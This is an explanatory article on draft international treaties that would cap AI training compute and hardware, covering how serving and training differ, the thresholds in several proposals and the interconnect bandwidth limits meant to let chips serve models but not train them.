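# Treaty proposals that permit only capped or inference-grade AI hardware, and their critics

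## Training, serving and the hardware each needs

Proposals for capped AI hardware are draft treaties and verification studies, written by research institutes and individual authors, that would let countries keep running their existing AI models but deny them the computing clusters that stronger models require. One of the fuller drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It aims to halt dangerous advances in capability while keeping current, safe applications available. That requires hardware that runs models well but trains them poorly, which is difficult because training and running models share much of the same arithmetic.

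A large language model consists of weights, which are a long list of numbers, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Training means computing and adjusting the weights, and a training run is one complete round of this. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues also count later adjustments, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as training because they change the weights.

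### One request through a served model

The *Introduction* to an online book about inference gives the example of a user who types "The quick brown fox jumps". Software splits the text into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips put all five through the model in a single forward pass, in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses the scores to pick the next token, perhaps "over".

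Engineers call this stage prefill. The chips also store some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, so they don't have to recompute them. In the next stage, decoding, the chips put only the new token through the layers, consult the cache, pick another token, and repeat until the answer is complete. According to a lecture at Princeton University, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, takes one second to produce the first token when running on Microsoft's cloud, and 20 milliseconds for each one after that. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about eleven seconds.

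*Framing LLM Inference*, a later chapter of the same online book, calculates that the cache for one request with a 4,096-token prompt takes up 1.34 gigabytes of memory in a model with 80 layers. The operator can delete the cache when the conversation ends. Processing the request does not change the model's weights.

Copies of a served model don't need to exchange data. If an operator has two copies and two users, each copy can handle one user independently. To serve twice as many people, the operator installs twice as many copies and sends each new request to whichever is free. Only text has to travel between a copy and the outside world.

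### One step of a training run

Training starts with the same forward pass. But the training text already contains its own continuation, so the chips can compare the model's prediction with the actual next token at every position at once. According to ACM Queue, this lets training process all the tokens of a sequence in parallel, while serving must generate its answer one token at a time. The comparison yields the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were.

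Next the chips go through the layers in reverse. This backward pass computes, for each weight, which way and how strongly a small change would move the loss. The results form the gradient, which has one number for every weight. The chips use the gradient, usually after some scaling and smoothing, to correct the weights. That completes the step, and the chips start again with the next batch of text.

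Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers run many copies of the model side by side and give each a different slice of the batch. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies, and training on the first copy's slice would lower it by 0.02, while training on the second's would raise it by 0.04. If the copies average their corrections, both move to 0.51 and remain the same model, which has learned from both slices. If they do not, one moves to 0.48 and the other to 0.54, and after thousands of steps the developer has two different models, each trained on half the data. Ordinary training avoids this by exchanging gradients at every step, so that every device applies an identical update, as *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (2026) describes. Some methods exchange information less often, and how far they can go is one of the main disputes about these treaties.

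Chips training a model together exchange gradients very often. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for a total of 6.3 × 10²⁴. On about 18,800 of Google's TPU v5p chips, running at half their peak speed, the job would take about 17 days. With 16 million tokens in a batch, it would require more than 900,000 steps, with a full exchange of gradients about every 1.5 seconds.

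Chips can exchange gradients while they compute, so whichever activity takes longer sets the pace. The time for computing shrinks as developers spread a batch over more chips. The time for the exchange does not, since a gradient has one number per weight however little text went into it. In the textbook's simplified model, the chips stay busy only while

B / X > C / W

where B is the number of tokens in the batch, X the number of chips, C the operations per second of one chip and W the bytes per second its network links can carry. For a TPU v5p on its ordinary links the right-hand side comes to about 2,550 tokens per chip. Cut the links to a tenth of their speed and each chip needs ten times as many tokens per step, or it sits idle waiting for the network. Developers can enlarge the batch to compensate, but only up to a point, because past a certain size extra text hardly improves the gradient.

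### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, developers run full copies of a model side by side, each on its own slice of the data. But the larger models do not fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. So developers also split the model itself, in three ways that they often combine.

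Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different chips, and each chip passes its activations to the next. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips. The chips must combine their partial results within each layer before continuing, so this method depends most on fast links. Expert parallelism suits models built from many sub-networks, called experts, of which each token uses only a few. Different chips hold different experts, and the system sends each token to the chips that hold its experts, then collects the results. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that expert parallelism requires far less communication than tensor parallelism.

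All three of these are used for serving as well as training. During serving, the chips that jointly hold one copy of a model constantly exchange data, but separate copies don't need to communicate with each other. The proposals try to exploit this.

### Units and scale

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it performs. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose findings the blog Inside Privacy summarises. All eight billion people on Earth, each doing one sum a second without rest, would need about 400 million years to do that many.

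FLOP/s measures how many floating-point operations hardware can perform per second. It is often confused with FLOP, which counts the total operations in a computation. An H100 has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Eight billion people each doing one operation per second would need about a day and a half to do what the chip does in one second.

The H100 is an accelerator, or AI chip, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Analysts convert the many models of accelerator into H100-equivalents, so a chip that computes twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. An H100 costs about as much as a new car, and a current AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Epoch AI put the world's working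 stock at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by speed on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit numbers. This difference seldom changes the ratio between two chips, because most chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long. A more serious problem for a treaty is that the unit leaves out memory and network links, on which serving depends heavily. Epoch AI's index page *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal totals in H100-equivalents could therefore differ considerably in how many users they can serve.

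Interconnect, or fabric, is the network that carries data between accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that links inside a data centre can exceed 400 gigabits a second for each chip. Links inside a single rack are faster still. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes a rack of 72 chips with a combined bandwidth of 130 terabytes a second.

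A pod is a group of accelerators with fast links to one another, which a limit treats as one unit. Scher and Thiergart use 128 H100s as their example, enough in their view to serve a large model efficiently. The chips in such a pod would draw about as much electricity as a hundred American homes. (Google calls much bigger groups pods, with 8,960 chips in the case of the TPU v5p, so the word alone tells a reader little about size.)

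### What a treaty could limit

Time connects these units. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a little over three weeks on 100,000 H100s working at half their peak speed. On one pod of 128 H100s, the same run would take about 50 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records a larger cluster of 200,000 chips, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and compares the power use of the largest systems to that of a medium-sized city.

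So a treaty could limit the number of chips in one group. It could also limit the computing rate of a single chip or a whole cluster, since a cap on numbers alone would weaken with every faster generation of hardware. Neither limit does much if the owner can wire the permitted groups together. About 780 pods of 128 chips contain 100,000 chips in total, and with fast enough links between them, a training run that would take one pod 50 years takes three weeks. A limit on the data rate between pods is meant to prevent this. A slow connection can easily carry text but not gradients, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the gap between the two is more than a millionfold for uncompressed data. The draft agreements use different combinations of these three limits, and some also cap the total FLOP of a run.

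Companies make little distinction in practice between hardware for training and hardware for serving. A training step begins with the same forward pass that serving consists of, so a chip that is good at training can usually serve as well, and companies move capacity between the two as needed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing capacity about evenly in 2025 between serving and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share had gone to research and development.

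Chip designers have begun to separate training from inference. In April 2026 Google announced two purpose-built processors, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). The previous generation used a single chip for both, Quartz (2026) reported. But Google split the line to improve efficiency. A chip tuned for serving still multiplies matrices, which is most of what training requires, so an owner who cared more about getting a forbidden model than about cost could presumably accept the inefficiency. The market may make inference-grade hardware cheaper, but it gives nobody a reason to make it incapable of training. A treaty would have to impose that restriction and give inspectors a way to check it.

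## What the draft agreements allow and forbid

Most of the published drafts would let states keep ordinary AI chips. They would ban training runs above a certain size and rely on reports, licences or inspectors to prevent the chips from being used for such runs. Some would also cap the computing speed of hardware, and two would let an international agency slow the links between chips. The oldest draft doesn't limit hardware, but it would forbid states from training new models above a certain size and from using many existing ones.

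### A ban that covers existing models

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a full treaty text that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. The treaty sorts AI systems by the computation used to develop them. Above 10²¹ FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", developers and users must show that they follow safeguards such as information security and outside audits. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", states must prohibit the system. According to the companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), most AI development falls below 10²¹ FLOP, where the treaty's thresholds impose no requirements.

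Miotti's treaty prohibits developing, possessing or using any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. The ban includes models completed years earlier. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that threshold by the middle of 2025, and the treaty, read literally, would have required withdrawing all of them. It also bans human-level AI regardless of how much computation is used.

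*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* does not limit hardware. Each state reports the amount and location of its "large concentrations" of advanced chips, a term the text does not quantify, and promises to negotiate access for independent evaluators. Every party has the same duties, and the treaty has no export controls to press other states to join. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, the treaty enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it, and any party may leave on six months' notice.

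Two proposals would bar states from training the largest models on their own but let a joint institution train them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes Miotti and Wasil's plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP while everyone else stayed below. It also describes Bilge's proposal for a joint safety laboratory that would take over at 10²³ FLOP.

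The treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A state could therefore argue that its run contained hardly any FLOP in the treaty's sense. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting both the equivalent 16-bit operations and all operations in whatever format the developer used, then applying the higher count.

### Higher ceilings and limits on speed

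*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and several co-authors, aims to hold off the risk of extinction from AI for at least 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Existential Risk Observatory's comparison of eight proposals, gives the plan's ceiling as 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the 2023 treaty. Developers would need a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP and above. They would also need one for any change, however small, that makes a finished model more capable.

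The plan also sets two limits on computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten put the prohibition at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s at peak speed) and the licensing requirement at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100). A state could keep clusters below 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and use them to serve models. It would give up independent frontier work, because the plan, as Aguirre (2025) describes it in *Keep the Future Human*, sends all such development through a single international body. Aguirre endorses the plan but expects it to need more political will than his own proposal.

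Aguirre's essay also sets a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP but counts more computation toward it. A model's total includes the computation used to prepare its data and to train any other model that supplied its training text. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling on single runs would allow both, but the smaller model breaks Aguirre's rule because its total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

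Aguirre's other cap limits the rate at which a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, because he wants to prevent AI systems from operating too quickly as well as from becoming too powerful. Such a limit on serving is unusual among these drafts. It is also loose, since 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The cap applies to a single AI system, so a country could presumably run many systems below it.

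For smaller amounts of computation, developers would register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any tightly linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. Aguirre also describes chips that can connect only to other chips on a stored list, which would cap the size of a cluster in hardware. He believes current chips already have the features for a first version.

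His plan would begin in the United States. Companies there would be asked to stop any run above the ceiling, with a warning that Washington might lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. The United States, China and other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency that could lower or raise the limits. The same limits would apply to all signatories. Export controls would deny high-end hardware to countries that stayed out.

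When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 could still grow roughly tenfold before reaching that ceiling. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that frontier training runs were growing four to five times a year, and at that pace they would reach it in about a year and a half. A treaty with this ceiling would not take away any existing model, and it would hardly slow the leading companies at first.

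Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) set the ban lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, in a proposal for a global "pause button". The proposal relies heavily on controls built into chips. Manufacturers would build in limits on computation and interconnection, and a chip would stop working unless its owner renewed a licence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposal also includes inspectors, export controls and caps on chip production. States would keep chips less capable than those on sale today, and a country outside the system would struggle to buy chips or the machines that make them.

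### Ordinary chips under inspection

Two closely related drafts take the opposite approach and leave the chips mostly as they are. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues published a revised version in November 2025. Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require reporting and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission.

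Under a separate rule, states may keep running existing models, however much computation went into them, but nobody may train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because developers have already released the weights of many large models. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large modifications.

The ban on new runs would restrict developers immediately. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its signatories to scrap dozens of large warships. Both drafts allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

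The hardware rule requires any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one group if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would require all three to be monitored. The 25-gigabit threshold only determines which chips count as a group, so monitored facilities may use much faster links.

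States would have 120 days to find and declare these groups. They would update their register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep ownership of their data centres and continue to sell access to old models. But if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The drafts also restrict research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and training spread across unmonitored sites, but they explicitly permit research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. The book's draft is broader and restricts any improvement in how efficiently people develop or use frontier models, which might include even a cheaper way to run an old model.

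Both drafts apply the same training limits to every party but give some parties more power over them. The book's draft creates a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions need a simple majority. If the agency does not answer a request for a training run within 30 days, the developer may proceed. Scher and colleagues' draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. A run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the coalition needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A French or Indian laboratory would thus need the consent of both governments, while each of those governments would need only the other's.

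Both drafts set a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that refuse to join. The book's draft also authorises states to act against anyone building superintelligence, whether or not their country has signed, first through measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, through sabotage or military attack.

### The thresholds side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in four of the eight proposals they list. The table starts from their figures and adds two proposals not on their list, the 2023 treaty and the draft from the book.

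| Draft | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Cap on computing speed | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP, with use and possession | 10²¹ FLOP | None | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, for running a model | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed | None listed |
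| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of old models | 10²² FLOP | Optional | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of old models | 10²² FLOP | Optional | 16 H100-equivalents |

Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies only to running models, so a training cluster could exceed it and still comply, provided that the training run stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists the figure beside the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of *A Narrow Path*, as if both were limits on processing speed in general.

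The limit of 16 H100s corresponds to a speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Oversight in the two inspection drafts therefore begins at a sixth of the speed that triggers a licence in *A Narrow Path* and about a sixtieth of Aguirre's figure.

### How long a capped cluster needs

The limits on hardware are there to make a forbidden run too slow to be worth attempting. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and in training it might sustain half of that. Sixteen of them then manage 8 × 10¹⁵ a second, and the time to reach the monitored level is

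10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. The banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues arrive at half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The table uses the slower rate throughout.

| Cluster, at half its peak speed | Amount of training | Time |
|---|---|---|
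| 16 H100s | 10²² FLOP | 2 weeks |
| 16 H100s | 10²³ FLOP | 5 months |
| 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years |
| Cluster with a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 years |
| Cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.6 months |

Someone secretly training a new model on 16 chips would need four years to break the limit on new training, which is a real obstacle. Breaking the separate limit on further training of an old model would take only five months, or about ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. Someone could download a large open model and train it past that limit on two ordinary servers, without ever owning enough hardware to attract an inspector. The drafts forbid this, but their hardware rule does little to stop it.

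The speed cap in *A Narrow Path* gives much better protection against a banned run on a single cluster. Even at peak speed, a cluster at the cap would need at least 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and its chips would be old by then. The plan's two licensing thresholds imply the same delay, since 10²⁵ FLOP divided by 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is also 10⁸ seconds. A cluster at 10²⁰ FLOP/s could finish the run in four months at full speed, and Aguirre's plan does not cap training clusters at all. His ceiling depends on the permission system for large clusters, which would have to detect the run and block it from continuing.

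All these times assume that a cluster works alone, without fast links to others, and that algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ at the start, and 16 H100s could do the work in under two months. Keeping the original protection would mean cutting the limit from 16 chips to less than one. Such progress is the main reason for the restrictions on research, which Scher and colleagues describe as unfortunate but necessary. Miotti's 2023 treaty instead provides for a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds.

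### Is sixteen chips too low?

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents brings almost every serious AI installation under international inspection. One Nvidia rack with 72 recent chips exceeds it several times over, and many university clusters would too. The commentary for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that very few individuals own this much hardware and that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. This addresses the concern about hobbyists better than the concern about universities and small companies, which could keep their chips only in a monitored facility. They could perhaps move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, which the commentary compares to ordinary cloud computing.

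The drafters might lower the limit. The book calls a limit half as large clearly safe, and both texts mention a possible reduction to eight.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of any such agreement into three tasks: preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

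The evidence for this is thin but consistent. In the one satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every data centre in the sample above ten megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Sales records help but also leave gaps. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

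Even a small hidden cluster can break the training ban. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, and 100 reach it in less than eight months. Clusters of a few dozen to several thousand chips can therefore violate the agreement while being too small for satellites to detect.

Scher and colleagues largely concede the point. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. For the smaller sites, they rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who would be rewarded and protected. These methods could work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but they are much weaker against a government that hides chips from its treaty partners, because it would also be conducting the search. As an alternative,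 Scher and colleagues suggest starting with sites above 100,000 chips and lowering the threshold in stages. This would match the rules to what inspectors can find but give states more time to hide hardware.

### Three designs that are easy to confuse

A treaty can cap the size or speed of clusters and chips. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose limits built into the chip. Such a cap restricts running AI models as well as training them, because it applies however the hardware is used.

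A treaty could instead require inference-grade hardware, which is good at serving models but poor at training them. None of these drafts clearly does so. The closest provision is an article in both Scher and colleagues' draft and the book's draft that lets the agency restrict bandwidth, computing speed or numerical precision to help distinguish permitted serving from forbidden training. The agency might never use this power, and the article gives no figures. Scher and colleagues say that chips connected by slow network cables could serve models but not train them, at least with the algorithms of 2025, but they offer this as one way to make inspection easier. Koopmanschap and Barten correctly mark "bandwidth/latency restrictions" as present in the proposal, but this could lead readers to think it contains an inference-only rule.

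The third design, which both of those drafts adopt, allows ordinary hardware under inspection. Miotti's 2023 treaty is a weak version of it, with self-reporting and a promise to negotiate about inspectors. Aguirre combines inspection with hardware controls that let large clusters run at full speed, but only with continuing permission.

Plan A, a July 2026 proposal from *AI 2040*, also regulates AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a guess that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. According to the essay, the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, so a three percent increase would be cancelled out in about a month. Scher and colleagues expect far greater losses from their own agreement, including the benefits of models that nobody trains, the American lead in AI,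 and money lost by industry and in financial markets.

The choice of design matters most if a state decides to leave the agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, legally serving old models under inspection, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours if its operator turned it to training. The drafts suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so only people or devices already inside could catch such a run in time. Scher and colleagues therefore call for continuous monitoring and list remote shutdown of the chips among the possible methods. By their reckoning, six hours of training would not produce a dangerous model, because the 10²⁴ limit leaves a margin. Other governments would have about three weeks to respond before a run reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states instead dismantled their chips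 and the factories that make them, a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips, despite the shorter warning, so that people could go on using the AI they already have.

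## How a bandwidth limit separates serving from training

The treaty drafts that would let an agency restrict bandwidth don't specify how much data should pass between groups of chips. Engineers have studied that question separately. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the fixed set. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes it as a small group of chips with tight links to one another and no easy way to link to others. The manufacturer builds in the restriction. A buyer can run a model on one set at full speed and buy more sets to serve more users, but can't easily join the sets into a training cluster.

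Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. Special network equipment groups the unmodified chips into pods. Chips inside a pod communicate at full speed, but the pod's connection to the outside passes through a device with a physical switch. The switch sets the connection to either a very low rate, such as 1 megabit a second (Mb/s), or an ordinary high one, such as 400 gigabits a second (Gb/s). Eight bits make a byte, so 1 Mb/s is 125 kilobytes (KB) a second.

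Inspectors can check the position of a switch by looking at it. Security cameras and random visits would show whether anyone had changed the wiring, and inspectors would also monitor the supply of network parts to make sure that cables approved as slow really are slow. The operator would not have to reveal its code, training data or model weights, which it most wants to keep secret. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the slow link was the pod's only connection, and for this Scher and Thiergart suggest measures such as putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

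AI companies already use a related control to prevent theft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing data, because a model's weights are so large that copying them through a slow link would take a long time. Preventing theft requires a slower link than discouraging training does. If gradients took ten hours to cross a link, that might be enough to discourage training across it, but ten hours would be too short to stop a thief from copying a whole model.

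### Built in or added on

A fixed set stays fixed for as long as the chips last, but it covers only chips made after the rule takes effect. Replacing the existing stock of roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost some $500 billion. A treaty could instead let the old chips wear out, but that would take years, during which they could still train models.

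Engineers can install network equipment around chips that are already running. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years, mostly to develop switches that inspectors can verify. The cheapest version is software that measures and limits traffic, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate engineers could install in a couple of person-weeks with no spending on equipment. But software gives little protection against a dishonest operator. A treaty between rival governments would need the switches, the cameras and a staff of inspectors who keep visiting for as long as the treaty lasts.

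The network version is also much easier to undo, which Scher and Thiergart count both for and against it. If researchers found a way to train large models safely, governments could lift the limit by changing some equipment, without scrapping any chips. They could also adjust the limit as training methods changed. States might be more willing to sign if they knew they could get out.

But a government that changed its mind could get out just as easily. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States later left. With two-position switches in place, a country could rejoin its pods into one large cluster about as fast as its technicians could walk down the rows, although inspectors would see it happen. Scher and Thiergart want something more permanent for a restriction meant to last decades. Limits inside the chips would hold longer, since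 a government would have to alter the chips or make new ones. Over enough years, a country with its own chip factories could make new chips.

### Gradients and tokens in Llama 3.1 405B

To find a suitable limit, Scher and Thiergart calculated how much data enters and leaves a pod during training and serving. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because Meta had published unusually full details about it. Each copy of the model ran on 128 H100s for most of its training, and they took that as the pod size.

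Training comes first. At two bytes per number, the gradient fills about 810 gigabytes. Meta's cluster completed a step every 6.2 seconds. In each step a pod has to send out its own gradient and take in the average of everyone's, so the link must carry

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

in each direction. This assumes that a central server collects and averages the gradients. Developers generally use other arrangements that are more efficient overall but send more data per pod, so 131 GB/s is a low estimate for ordinary training.

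In serving, only tokens cross the edge. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Meta reported that 16 chips could read prompts at about 5,000 tokens a second. At the same speed per chip, a pod of 128 reads 40,000 tokens a second, which comes to 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower, about 1,000 tokens a second on 16 chips, and needs only 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart used the higher figure, as if the pod did nothing but read. The ratio is

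131 GB/s ÷ 85 KB/s ≈ 1.5 million.

In one training step, a pod takes in 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, about 278 KB of text in compact form and roughly the length of a short novel, and computes 810 gigabytes of corrections. A serving pod given the same passages would send back a few answers.

A limit can't rely on this whole gap, because some training methods exchange gradients less often or in compressed form. Scher and Thiergart therefore assumed a developer who sends 100 times less data at each exchange and makes 100 times fewer exchanges. Together these cut traffic 10,000-fold, to 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes (MB) a second. The two factors come from separate experiments, one of which covered only fine-tuning, and nobody had shown that combining them gives the full reduction at Llama's size. Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment a large source of error.

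The limit then has to lie between 85 KB/s and 13.1 MB/s. The suggested limit is 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction, which is almost 50% more than a serving pod needs but about a hundredth of what a low-communication training run needs. Each 8.1-gigabyte exchange in that run would take 18 hours, while the chips would finish the computing between exchanges in about ten minutes. Meta's cluster processed 2.6 million tokens a second, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would take it about 67 days. At a hundredth of that speed, the run would take 18 years.

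Like the caps on computing speed, then, the limit works by delay and does not make the run impossible.

### Loading the model

A model's weights take up as much space as its gradient. At 125 KB/s, an operator would need 75 days to load Llama 3.1 405B into a pod before the pod could answer any requests. Scher and Thiergart say the hardware would be unusable if a treaty imposed the limit without an exception.

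Their solution is to let the operator switch a pod's link to high speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the weights would transfer in 16 seconds. They leave the details to later work, though some are important. For example, a pod that crashed and lost its copy of the weights just after the link closed could be out of service for two days, unless it kept another copy on drives inside the pod.

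Sarbakysh and Moskvin met the same problem when they tested a limit on real machines. Ordinary text serving stayed far below the limit, but loading the model exceeded it. They suggest that inspectors could judge total traffic over a longer period or allow infrequent bursts. Alternatively, the operator could send the weights to a server that the inspectors trust, which would confirm that they belong to a permitted model before passing them to the pod. This requires more equipment and a list of permitted models but, unlike a timetable, ties the fast connection to a particular use. They also point out that loading a model only sends weights into the pod, whereas training sends data both ways, so an exception could lift the limit for incoming traffic only.

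Separate limits on incoming and outgoing data may also be useful in normal service. A pod that spends most of its time generating long answers sends out tokens slowly, so Scher and Thiergart would give it a very low outgoing limit.

### One model across many pods

Besides gradients, pods might exchange activations, as they would in pipeline parallelism. This method tolerates limited bandwidth better than data parallelism does, so Scher and Thiergart checked it separately.

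An activation is much larger than the token it represents. In Llama 3.1 405B, an activation consists of 16,384 numbers, nearly 33 KB at two bytes each, while the token takes up about two bytes. Training also sends a gradient of the same size back through the layers, so each token causes about 31,000 times as much traffic between pods as a token that a user sends as input. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious figure of 1,000 times or more. Both figures are much smaller than the 1.5 million for gradients.

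It is still wide enough. They imagine a data centre with 128 pods of 128 H100s that claims to be serving but is really training one enormous model, 128 times as deep as Llama, with a section in each pod. To favour the developer, they assume that the model has unusually small activations of 5,000 numbers, or 10,000 bytes. A link at the suggested limit can then carry

125,000 bytes/s ÷ 10,000 bytes per token = 12.5 tokens/s.

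If compression improved this a hundredfold, the pods would process 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta's cluster. Fifteen trillion tokens would take around 380 years. The pipeline check leaves about twenty times more margin than the check on low-communication exchange of gradients, so the gradient check determines how low the limit has to be. Scher and Thiergart add that new designs might allow much more compact activations, and that activations grow more slowly than models do, so this margin could shrink too.

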